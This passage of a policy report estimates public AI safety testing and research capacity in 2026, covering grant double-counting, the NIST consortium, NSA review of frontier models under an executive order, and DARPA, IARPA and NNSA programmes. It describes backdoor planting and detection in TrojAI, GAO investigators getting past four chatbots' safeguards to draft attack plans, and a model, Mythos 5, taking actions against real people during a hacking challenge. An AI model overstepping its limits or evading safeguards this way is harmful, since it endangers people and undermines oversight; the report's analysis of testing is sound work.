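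Even the university's £100,000 may already be partly counted elsewhere. British universities receive block grants for research from Research England, which is also part of UKRI, and use them partly to cover costs that project grants leave out. A count of UKRI's whole research budget would already include any of the £100,000 that came from these grants. Tuition fees or an endowment might pay the rest, and only that portion would be missing from every public total.

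Students are the hardest item to value. At replacement cost, a doctoral student who does half as much as a researcher on £60,000 a year is worth £30,000, but the student is there to be trained and may spend the first year learning the subject. The Canadian government's first AI safety Catalyst Grants are also hard to value. Brooks (2025) reported in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* that each of ten projects would get C$100,000 for a year and support up to two postdoctoral researchers. A project with two would have at most C$50,000 for each, so other budgets probably pay part of the cost.

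### One grant in three totals

Canada's part in the Alignment Project shows how the same money can be counted in several totals. Linglong Kong, another Amii researcher, is studying whether statistical corrections during training can stop a model from picking up unwanted habits. Amii (2026) put his grant at C$165,000 for a year, with the option of a second. The grant is part of the Alignment Project's £27 million and also of CIFAR's research programme for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a programme that received C$27 million from the government. The programme is a component of the institute, which was created after a C$50 million federal commitment to AI safety, according to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024). The C$27 million is therefore probably part of the C$50 million.

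Adding all three totals, at C$1.85 to the pound, gives about £69 million. Counting the CIFAR programme only once and removing Canada's C$1 million from the Alignment Project reduces the sum to about £53 million.

*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports four projects at up to C$165,000 each a year. At the maximum, all four would cost C$660,000 for one year and C$1.32 million for two, which is more than the C$1 million commitment. Either some projects will stop after a year, or they will get less than the maximum, or someone else will pay the difference.

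Britain has the same problem on a larger scale. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000 for research on protecting society from AI-related risks, two parts of UKRI ran the assessment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the grants' combined value as up to £4 million and credits them to AISI. Someone searching UKRI's records for AI safety projects might credit the same grants to UKRI. A university that won one would also report it as research income, so it could appear in a third total. UKRI's unpublished share of the Alignment Project could also be counted more than once.

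Counting each sum only where it leaves its original payer avoids double counting. This requires a reference number that stays with the grant as it passes between organisations, or at least a published list of who paid for what. The Alignment Project publishes its list of awardees but not each backer's share, so outsiders can't trace its grants back to the original payers.

Counting results has a similar problem, because more than one government may claim the same result. LawZero has also secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. That is about six times the size of the whole Alignment Project, the AISI fund that gave LawZero no more than about £1 million. The sums are separate and can be added, but the British, Canadian and German governments may eventually all list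 the same AI system among their achievements.

### How many public grants there are

No government appears to have published a full count of public grants for AI safety research in 2025 or 2026. The available figures cover single programmes: 10 Canadian Catalyst Grants, 20 AISI grants for protecting society, and 60 grants from the Alignment Project's first round. These 90 grants are worth up to about £31 million, including money from companies and charities. This total excludes later Canadian grants and ordinary research council grants on the same subjects.

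American figures are older and less certain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* examined a random sample of grants made by the National Science Foundation's computer science directorate between 2018 and 2022. It estimated that 10% to 15% of the directorate's AI funding each year went to "trustworthy AI", which includes work on privacy and fairness as well as on making models robust and understandable. Robustness alone received about 6%. The safety share could therefore be 6% or 15%, depending on the definition, and the grants predate most of today's safety institutes.

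Poor records would make a new count difficult. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of how American agencies deal with AI in their grants, used 40,514 original funding notices from 2009 to 2024 and found AI grants that the government's spending records had missed. But a notice describes what an agency hopes to fund, and the winning projects may be different. Defence research grants to universities add another set of accounts to check.

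### The NIST AI consortium

The American consortium has many more partners than the Alignment Project, but almost nothing is known about what they do. NIST set it up in 2024, alongside the centre now called CAISI, to get advice from companies, universities and other organisations on measuring AI safety. It began with about 200 members and grew to about 280. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name in 2026, making it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. At the time, NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

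The renamed consortium has six task groups, covering testing and evaluation, the science of measurement, risks and impacts, the bias and limitations of generative AI, documentation, and chemical and biological security. Several of these are close to CAISI's own work. NIST asked organisations with relevant technical skills to come forward. It said that it would choose new members first come, first served, and that existing members would stay if they signed an amendment.

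Membership numbers are a poor guide to capacity because they don't measure how much time each member contributes. If each of the consortium's 280 members gave one working day a month, together they would supply the equivalent of about 15 full-time people, worth $3.8 million a year at $250,000 each. If each gave one day a year, they would supply the equivalent of little more than one full-time person, worth about $320,000.

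As on the TRAINS Taskforce, some members may have joined mainly for their own benefit. A company can learn early which measurements NIST favours and argue for ones that suit its products, and a university can make useful contacts. NIST staff also have to spend time reading comments from 280 organisations.

The consortium may have done work that is not public. A member may have supplied test questions on chemical weapons that NIST has good reason to keep private, and the task groups may be more active since the reorganisation. But NIST could publish the number of tests that members helped to design without revealing their contents, as CAISI did with the number of its evaluations. Until NIST publishes something like this, a count of American safety capacity should list the consortium as zero, with a note that the true figure is probably higher.

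## Model testing by the US National Security Agency

The National Security Agency's (NSA) contribution is even harder to count than NIST's, because the NSA has better reasons for secrecy. The NSA is the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks. On 2 June 2026 President Trump made its director responsible for deciding which AI models are good enough at hacking to need special handling. CAISI's budget does not include whatever the NSA spends on this work, and the NSA's own budget is secret.

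### What the executive order requires

Much of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) is about defending computer networks. It requires CISA, the cybersecurity agency in the Department of Homeland Security, to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. CISA must also help state governments, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. The Treasury, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, must set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

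Section 3 of the order, on testing, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA sixty days, until 1 August, to create a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for submitting models to the government. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a method for scoring the results. Under the order, a model that reaches a certain threshold on the classified benchmark is a "covered frontier model".

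The NSA director makes the final determination, which could mean that he sets the threshold, decides which models reach it, or both. He has to consult the National Cyber Director (the White House official in charge of cyber policy), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. He does not have to consult the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI. The order has the three lead agencies consult the secretary, through the director of NIST, when they design the benchmark and the framework. NIST can therefore advise on how to build the test, but the order gives it no part in deciding which models reach the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body like NIST.

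Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because developers could train their models on published tasks and foreign hackers would learn which abilities the NSA finds most worrying. But keeping the threshold secret also makes it hard for outsiders to notice when it is out of date. If cyber capabilities double every four months, as AISI estimated in April, a threshold set at the level of the best model in August 2026 would be an eighth of the best model's level a year later. The NSA would have to keep raising the threshold or review a growing number of ordinary models.

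The benchmark covers only cyberattacks. The order does not provide for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons or evades human control, both of which CAISI and AISI study.

### Thirty days of access

The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", the organisations that get it early, and can choose those partners together with the government. The 30 days come before the release to partners, although news reports often describe them as coming before the public release, which may be weeks later.

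Thirty days of access is long enough to run existing tests. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, took 42.6 hours, and testers can run many copies at once. But thirty days is too short to build a new test of that kind, which took AISI five months. The value of the access therefore depends on how good the benchmark is before testers get the model.

The order may also help explain why, in September, the White House wanted American agencies to test new models before AISI did. The order describes that sequence if AISI is a trusted partner. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody outside the process knew whether foreign governments would qualify as trusted partners, and that the British government had not answered Axios' questions.

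Section 3 states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer that never contacts the NSA does not violate the order. That limit applies only to Section 3, and the government has other powers, such as the export controls it put on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to everyone would halt all releases of new frontier models. OpenAI then limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. A company deciding whether to volunteer for review therefore has to consider whether the government might restrict its next model if it declines.

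### The framework that nobody outside can read

A White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration then decided not to publish it. The order requires a classified benchmark but not a secret framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling", according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

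Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August, from leaked contents, that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, keep detailed logs and limit its employees' access. Fortune (2026) took this to mean that a company's own staff might not be able to use the model freely during the government's evaluation. That would be expensive for a company that uses its newest models for its own research. It would also reduce the risk of agents escaping from tests inside companies, which AISI warned about in October.

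The framework excludes open models, although the order makes no such distinction. By AISI's measurements, leading open models are four to seven months behind closed ones at cyberattacks. If that gap holds, a hacking ability that the NSA found in a closed model in August 2026 would reach open models between December and the following March. Reviewing open models before their weights are published could help, but many of the strongest come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA. Fortune also described a worry among developers of open models that customers may prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

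A month later, companies that had seen the framework were still unsure how it worked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September listed unanswered questions about how a developer should approach the government, who reviews the models, and what counts as a covered model. One source said the government's definition amounted to telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model.

### Which companies take part

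No official list of participants is public. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for review, and that the White House was pressing Meta to join. The framework did not exist yet, so the agreement Meta had not signed may have been with CAISI. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, named Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as companies allowed to see the framework. Forlini named some of the companies at the White House meeting on 4 August.

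| Company | Known dealings with the government over testing in 2026 | Named at the 4 August meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tightened security on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 with the government before they returned to sale | Yes |
| OpenAI | Worked with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July | Yes |
| Google | Gave the government 3.5 Flash Cyber before its release in July | No |
| Microsoft | Signed an agreement with CAISI in May | Yes |
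| Meta | Under pressure to join in June | Yes |
| Nvidia | None reported | Yes |
| xAI | Signed an agreement with CAISI in May | No |

The table lists the companies that talk to the government about testing, but it doesn't show that the NSA has tested any of their models under the framework, because a company can attend a meeting without submitting anything.

The agency's clearest statement came on 27 August, when Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an industry event, "We want access to all the models" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). He described many conversations with the leading developers, but didn't name them or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the review programme was fully running.

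"Access" could also mean that the NSA uses a model through the company's service like any other customer, runs a copy inside a government system, or tests a model's security before putting it on classified networks. That testing is a form of assurance, meaning evidence that a system is secure enough to use, but it is a different task from judging whether a model is too dangerous to release. An agency that collects foreign intelligence would want all the models even if it had no interest in AI safety.

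### Staff, money and results

Neither the order nor Kosiba specified a budget or how many testers there are. The order provides no new money and makes its tasks "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the NSA has to pay for testing from funds it already has or later gets from Congress. The order also expands a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists, which may help the agencies recruit, but it doesn't specify how many of them would test AI models.

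The NSA had an AI Security Center before the order, and its website now calls AI "SI", after the president's preferred term, super intelligence. The NSA says the centre's aims include developing, evaluating and promoting good security practice, and that it detects and counters vulnerabilities in AI systems. In 2026 the centre also became the main source of expertise for a joint task force with US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. The task force studies how to run commercial models safely on the most secret networks, and aims to deploy them faster.

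A shortage of computing power may limit the NSA's model testing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were especially short of advanced chips because they had budgeted too little for suitable facilities in earlier years. New chips would help the NSA run models on classified systems, but money for general intelligence computing is not the same as funding for model testing.

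The closest thing to a published result is a disputed remark about Mythos. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that the model broke into almost all of the country's classified systems within hours. Defense One (2026) reports that an American official later told a journalist at The Economist that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was part of an exercise to test the security of internal networks. The two accounts are compatible if Mythos found serious weaknesses in the networks it was allowed to attack. But they imply very different levels of danger, and outsiders have no report they can use to check either one.

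The New York Times reported in August that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks, and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. These experiments probably teach the NSA a lot about what the model can do. They also mean that the agency judging whether a model is dangerous at hacking wants to use that ability.

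### What happened to CAISI

CAISI lost leaders, publicity and influence in the same months. In April the White House asked its director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only a few days in the job. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times. By early May the director was Chris Fall, who welcomed the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI (Gold 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). ABC News reported that the former researcher's replacement, presumably Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director, and other staff have left.

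White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements while they finished the executive order. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed to give security more weight in testing. The framework was finished by August, but CAISI had still not resumed publishing by November. Members of Congress had been asking since August why it had stopped.

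According to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, CAISI kept evaluating models internally, and its parent body, NIST, launched a new platform in late July, the AI Technology Evaluation, to grade models' performance in selected areas. The platform is some evidence that civilian measurement of AI continued, though grading performance is different from looking for dangerous capabilities.

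CAISI seems to have had little part in the most important decisions. According to Transformer, its test results hardly influenced the decision on Mythos. Its role in the restrictions on GPT-5.6 is unclear, because Forlini describes the government working with OpenAI without saying which agency did the work. If CAISI did most of the testing for both decisions, the published accounts omit this.

In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* listed four leaders: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None is from the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press revealed a request that CAISI's leaders report informally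 to a White House office. Critics feared that political staff could alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

### More capacity or less

Testing arguably grew in 2026 and moved to people better equipped to do it. The NSA employs professional hackers with security clearances and can test a model against the networks the agency would have to defend. CAISI leads only on unclassified evaluations and has a tiny budget. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told CNN in May that CAISI lacked the staff and computing power of the big companies. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for spy agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking, according to Defense One's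 *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, wants developers to disclose any model that reaches the level set by the classified benchmark, even during development.

This argument is persuasive about skills, but it doesn't show that total capacity grew. The NSA had belonged to CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce since November 2024, so its experts could already help with CAISI's tests. The order put the NSA in charge of the most important decision. That adds capacity only if the NSA assigns more people to testing, or if companies show it models that CAISI would not have seen.

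The security agencies may instead have taken over a civilian tester's work, as some administration officials complained, and hidden its findings. Before June, CAISI could share its results with the public and other researchers, and analysts quoted in the Hindustan Times article doubted this would continue if security agencies had more control. AI Now argued, based on the leaks, that the framework misses many of the central concerns about AI safety.

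This reading is right about the findings, since CAISI published assessments before June and then stopped on the White House's instructions. It is less convincing about testing capacity, because CAISI kept evaluating models and still had its $10 million. Losing leaders and staff probably slowed its work, but there are no figures on how much.

The two readings can both be right because they concern different risks. In cyber, the government may well have more capacity than it had in 2025, but it keeps more of the results to itself. For biological and chemical weapons, the order added no tests, and CAISI can no longer publish its own. Himes wanted the Commerce Department to have a role in AI policy as well.

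### How much of it counts as safety capacity

Only part of the NSA's work counts as AI safety capacity under the purpose test. Testing an unreleased model to see whether it could carry out a dangerous cyberattack is the same kind of work that safety institutes do. Looking for weaknesses in Iranian networks is intelligence work, even if the same person does both with the same model. Testing whether a model is safe to install on a classified network falls between the two, because it protects the NSA's own systems but might also reveal a flaw that affects every user.

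The same specialists could appear under the review programme, the Cyber Command task force and the TRAINS Taskforce, so an estimate has to count their hours once and include only the hours they spend on safety testing.

The NSA's programme fails the control test for CAISI, which can't direct it or call on its staff. The NSA doesn't fully control the programme either. In June, during the dispute over export controls, another arm of the government interrupted access to Mythos 5 for parts of the agency.

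Staff costs can still be roughly estimated by assuming that each review lasts the full 30 days, or about a tenth of a working year, and that a tester costs $250,000 a year.

| Testers on each model | 10 models a year | 20 models a year | 40 models a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1.3m | $2.5m | $5.0m |
| 10 | $2.5m | $5.0m | $10.0m |
| 20 | $5.0m | $10.0m | $20.0m |

Only a handful of companies make frontier models, so 20 reviews a year would be a lot. With ten testers each, they would cost $5 million, a third of CAISI's $15 million including the technology loan. Building and updating the benchmark would add to this, as would computing if the companies didn't supply it free. This estimate is for a programme that works as the order intended. If companies submitted only two models a year in total, ten testers on each would cost $500,000.

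### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can read which agencies the order puts in charge and what companies and officials choose to say about particular models. They cannot check the benchmark, the threshold, the number of models reviewed or whether the NSA has designated any model as covered.

A secret finding can still meet the disclosure test if it reaches someone who can act on it. The order lets the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the Treasury's clearinghouse could pass on fixes for software flaws that a model finds. But no public record shows that either has happened.

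The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, has shown how much a government tester can publish without helping an attacker. In spring 2026 its investigators covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). They gave two platforms a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and the other two a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. They got past each platform's safeguards in less than 12 hours and combined the models' answers with outside sources and their own experience to assemble plans that GAO judged largely viable. GAO published the findings on 18 November but withheld the prompts and methods, and did not say which platform gave which answers.

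The GAO example has limits. GAO tested products that anyone can use, while the NSA would test unreleased models against secret standards, and even a score might reveal sensitive information. GAO also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the platforms. But the NSA could at least publish how many models it had reviewed and how many had reached the threshold, as CAISI published its count of evaluations in May.

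The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs purely on faith in institutions, without verifiable evidence. The same standard is reasonable for a government's claim to have tested an AI model. Without knowing how many reviews the NSA has done, Congress can't tell whether the programme adds a lot to American testing or is a standing invitation that few companies have accepted.

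Two efforts may produce more information. Senator Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security committee, has promised a hearing early in the new Congress on AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four government bodies in August for the framework's text, participants and legal basis, and sued them on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) says the group also asked for the terms on which companies take part. The defendants are the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House science office. The NSA is not a defendant, and American law exempts properly classified records from such requests. Even if the group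 wins completely, the suit will therefore probably reveal the rules and the companies that accepted them, but not how any model scored.

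## US defence research programmes and nuclear laboratories

The NSA tests finished models, while other defence and intelligence agencies fund research on how to test them. CAISI's budget does not include this spending either. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the American military, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does the same for the intelligence agencies. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear arsenal, has helped Anthropic assess what information its models can provide about building nuclear weapons.

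Defence agencies do three kinds of work that a budget might label "AI". The first is research on problems that any advanced model could have, such as hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss. The second is assurance of particular military systems, such as a drone that has to recognise vehicles while an enemy tries to fool it. The third uses AI to defend something else, as in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which looked for new ways to protect the software that runs critical infrastructure. That work may make infrastructure safer but not AI, so it fails the purpose test. GovConWire's *Diving Into 3 Key DARPA AI Programs* reported that about 70% of DARPA's programmes use AI, so counting them all as AI safety would include most of the agency's programmes.

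### TrojAI and hidden behaviour

A Trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that stays hidden until a particular input triggers it. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, gives the example of a model that reads traffic signs. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data and labels each one as a speed limit sign. The model still reads ordinary stop signs correctly, so it passes an ordinary test, but a car that relied on it might drive past any stop sign with a yellow square on it.

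IARPA announced its TrojAI programme in 2019 to find out whether testers could detect such behaviour, according to Resilience Media (2026). The organisers trained large sets of models, planted Trojans in some of them, and challenged outside teams to identify them. Because the organisers knew which models had Trojans, they could score every detection method. IARPA posted the scores on a public leaderboard, and after each round a separate team studied where the methods worked and where they failed.

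Weight analysis and trigger inversion became the dominant approaches. Weight analysis looks for signs of tampering in a model's weights, while trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. The programme's final report, by Reese and 63 co-authors (2026), describes both, along with ways to reduce the danger in models already in use, and lists unsolved problems.

Safety institutes have a similar worry, that a model will behave well during tests and differently afterwards. But TrojAI's teams were looking for behaviour that someone had planted deliberately. A model might also acquire a bad tendency by accident, with no clear trigger for a tester to find, and a method that detects planted Trojans well could miss it. Weight analysis also requires access to the weights, so it is most useful for open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that CAISI might want to assess.

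IARPA is funded through the intelligence budget, for which the US government publishes only an overall total. The Defense Department's public research budget books don't include IARPA's TrojAI programme, and the agency does not seem to have published what the programme cost.

### AI Quantified and the search for guarantees

DARPA's AI Quantified programme responds to a weakness in nearly all AI testing, including CAISI's. Testers give a model a set of questions and count the right answers, but according to DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, there is no reason to believe that the model would give the same answers if they reworded the questions, let alone in real use.

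Suppose a tester draws 1,000 questions at random from a large bank, and the model gives no dangerous answers. The tester can be 95% confident that the model would fail on less than about 0.3% of the whole bank, because a model with a 0.3% failure rate would have only a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 questions (0.997 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.05). This limit applies only to questions from that bank, so it means very little if users ask different questions or an attacker deliberately looks for the worst ones.

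AI Quantified is testing whether mathematical theory, combined with better measurement, can support guarantees that hold more widely. The researchers want to predict which capabilities a model has, when they will appear and why. DARPA's June 2024 call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, set out three levels of difficulty, from predictions about a specific problem, to classes of problems, to what DARPA called the "natural class level".

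The military wants such guarantees before it relies on AI for important decisions, but they would be just as useful to anyone else. DARPA (2024) presented the programme as a way to deploy generative AI safely "across the DoD and society", so it belongs with research on advanced models in general.

DARPA awarded a contract to SRI International, a research institute in California, on 15 May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). Another contractor, the software company Kitware, has a $3.7 million award and describes its work in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). It is building tests that generate new questions in text and images, including deliberately difficult ones unlike those a model has seen before. It planned to present the work at a workshop at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in December 2025.

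Patrick Shafto, who manages AI Quantified, reviewed the programme's first year in a talk at ICML in 2026, *Combining theory and benchmarks*. In his summary, he said testers still have "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". He also said he would highlight promising approaches. A year is a short time for a project this ambitious, and it could easily fail. So far, it has given civilian testers ideas and some tools for building tests, but no performance guarantee that they could apply to a frontier model.

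### The nuclear classifier

According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic and the NNSA announced a joint safeguard in August 2025, a classifier that tries to distinguish a student asking how reactors work from someone seeking help with a weapon. The two had been working for more than a year on how to deploy Claude safely in top secret settings.

The partners had to build the classifier without sharing everything they knew. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear* reported that the NNSA supplied a list of signs that a conversation might be dangerous. The developers then wrote more than 300 artificial prompts to test the classifier instead of using real customers' conversations, so Anthropic didn't need to give the government its users' messages. The NNSA checked the classifier's judgements and helped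 refine it, presumably without needing to give Anthropic any weapon designs.

The classifier was right 96% of the time in preliminary testing, which means about a dozen mistakes in 300 prompts. The accuracy figure alone does not show how many of these were missed threats and how many were false alarms, and this matters because dangerous conversations are probably very rare. If one nuclear conversation in 10,000 were dangerous, a classifier that caught 96% of those but wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would flag about 100 harmless conversations for every dangerous one. It might still be a useful filter if someone reviewed the flagged conversations, but Anthropic would be wrong to block every user it flagged.

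Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the company had already deployed the classifier on Claude's traffic and that early data suggested it performed well. No independent tester seems to have published a check of this.

Neither partner seems to have published what the work cost, but checking the prompts may have been very cheap. If two NNSA experts each spent 15 minutes on each of 300 prompts, they would have needed 150 hours in total, which would cost about $21,000 at $250,000 per person for a year of 220 eight-hour days. The list of danger signs and the earlier testing must have taken much longer, but at the same rate even five specialists working full-time for a year would have cost $1.25 million.

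Nobody can legally sell classified knowledge of weapon design, so replacement cost is a poor guide to its value, as it is for unreleased models. The Energy Department and its laboratories already employ people with this knowledge, so they can contribute a lot to AI safety at little cost.

### SABER and military systems

Military AI assurance is mostly about deliberate attacks by an enemy. DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to set up a red team for the military's own AI systems. DARPA's *SABER* explains that much earlier research dealt with natural problems, such as an environment that no longer resembles the data a system learned from. Deliberate attacks are a harder problem.

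Researchers have fooled AI systems in many ways, but mostly in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. DARPA notes that these results don't necessarily show how well an attack would work in a military operation. An attack that fools an image recognition program on a computer might fail against a moving drone that sees its target through dust, at an angle and for two seconds. SABER is meant to find out which attacks still work under operational conditions, and to collect and develop the tools for carrying them out.

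DARPA published its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, on 12 March 2025 and briefed possible bidders the same day. The programme covers autonomous ground and air systems. In February 2026 the arms company BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). DARPA has announced SABER's goals, but no results seem to be public, and many may never be, given the subject.

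DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the programme's exercises do not include large language models, because SABER focuses on discriminative AI, meaning models that sort things into categories rather than produce text or pictures. This scope excludes nearly everything that CAISI and AISI test.

Even if SABER did include chatbots, it would test them for different risks than civilian testers do. Its testers assume that the soldier using the system is on their side and that the threat comes from an outside enemy. The user of a public chatbot may be the threat, because they may want help with a poison or a cyberattack. With an agent, the threat may be the model itself, as when Mythos 5 took actions against real people and organisations during AISI's hacking challenge. Showing that a drone can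 identify a tank covered in misleading stickers therefore gives civilian testers almost no evidence about either problem.

Some of SABER's methods may still transfer. In the same answers, DARPA thought experience of attacking language models would probably be somewhat relevant, and it accepted attacks on the system around a model, such as the software it runs in. AISI also has to consider the software around an agent. The overlap may grow as the armed forces adopt commercial models. But the chance that the two teams might learn from each other doesn't justify counting SABER's money towards CAISI's capacity.

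### How to read a defence budget line

To find what DARPA spends on such work, one has to go through several layers of budget documents. The top layer, a list called the R-1, gives one total for each program element, which is a group of related projects. The R-1s for fiscal 2025 to 2027 have no separate line for AI Quantified or SABER (Department of Defense, *Exhibit R-1 FY 2025 President's Budget*, 2024; Department of Defense, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)*, 2025; Department of War, as the department is now named, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)*, 2026).

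DARPA's budget books divide each program element into projects and describe the programmes within them. An older example is the Information and Communications Technology program element, whose figures come from DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (2018) and *Information & Communications Technology* (2019).

| What the books contain | What it means |
|---|---|
| PE 0602303E | The code for the program element: 06 is research and development, 02 is applied research and E is DARPA |
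| $341.9m for fiscal 2017 | Money for a year that had already ended |
| $392.8m for fiscal 2018 | The figure for the year in progress |
| $395.3m for fiscal 2019 | The president's request, which Congress could change |
| $376.9m for fiscal 2020 | An early plan, a year before the actual request |
| Project IT-04 | A part of the program element, called Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis |
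| $25.0m "Congressional Add" to IT-04 for fiscal 2019 | Money that Congress added for DARPA's AI research |

The $395 million that DARPA requested in fiscal 2019 covered all of its applied research on information and communications technology, not only AI. The added $25 million, about 6% of that sum, was for AI. Even this wasn't a safety budget, since the project's title suggests that much of its work was about getting people and machines to work together. Identifying safety spending requires reading the descriptions of individual programmes and deciding which pass the purpose test.

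The year in the document's title can also mislead. The fiscal 2025 books contain the Pentagon's request for that year, made in March 2024, before the year began. The actual figures for fiscal 2025 are in the fiscal 2027 list, published in April 2026. Even the 2024 figure in the fiscal 2025 list is a stopgap, because Congress hadn't finished the 2024 budget when officials prepared the list.

DARPA rearranged its program elements in fiscal 2026, which makes comparisons between years harder. The request for its old basic research line fell to zero, according to HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences*, but DARPA had not given up basic research. Work under the old Tactical Technology line moved to a new line called Access and Awareness. Forecast International's *DARPA’s Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026) lists two projects that had no funding in fiscal 2025 and a combined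 request of $1.4 billion for 2026, although they largely continued earlier work under new names.

Those two projects make up about four-fifths of a $1.7 billion program element. According to HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*, the element lists its classified programmes as a single project with no details. If one of these programmes tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, its cost would be public only as an unknown part of a larger sum.

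### The general research beside CAISI's budget

SABER is the only one of the four programmes that is clearly about particular military systems. TrojAI, AI Quantified and the nuclear classifier concern advanced models more generally, so they are the ones to compare with CAISI's budget. TrojAI had ended by early 2026, so it should add little or nothing to current spending, although its results remain useful.

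AI Quantified probably makes up most of the rest. DARPA's accounts would show the programme's total cost, under whichever project the agency now puts it, but the contracts allow a rough estimate without that figure. Kitware, whose own contract is worth $3.7 million, mentions a large number of teams. If the other teams get about the same and the contracts last three years, the cost depends mainly on how many teams there are. The figures below also include $1.25 million a year for five NNSA specialists.

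| Teams in AI Quantified | AI Quantified a year | With the NNSA specialists | Compared with CAISI's $10m appropriation | Compared with $15m, including half the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $6.2m | $7.4m | 0.7 times | 0.5 times |
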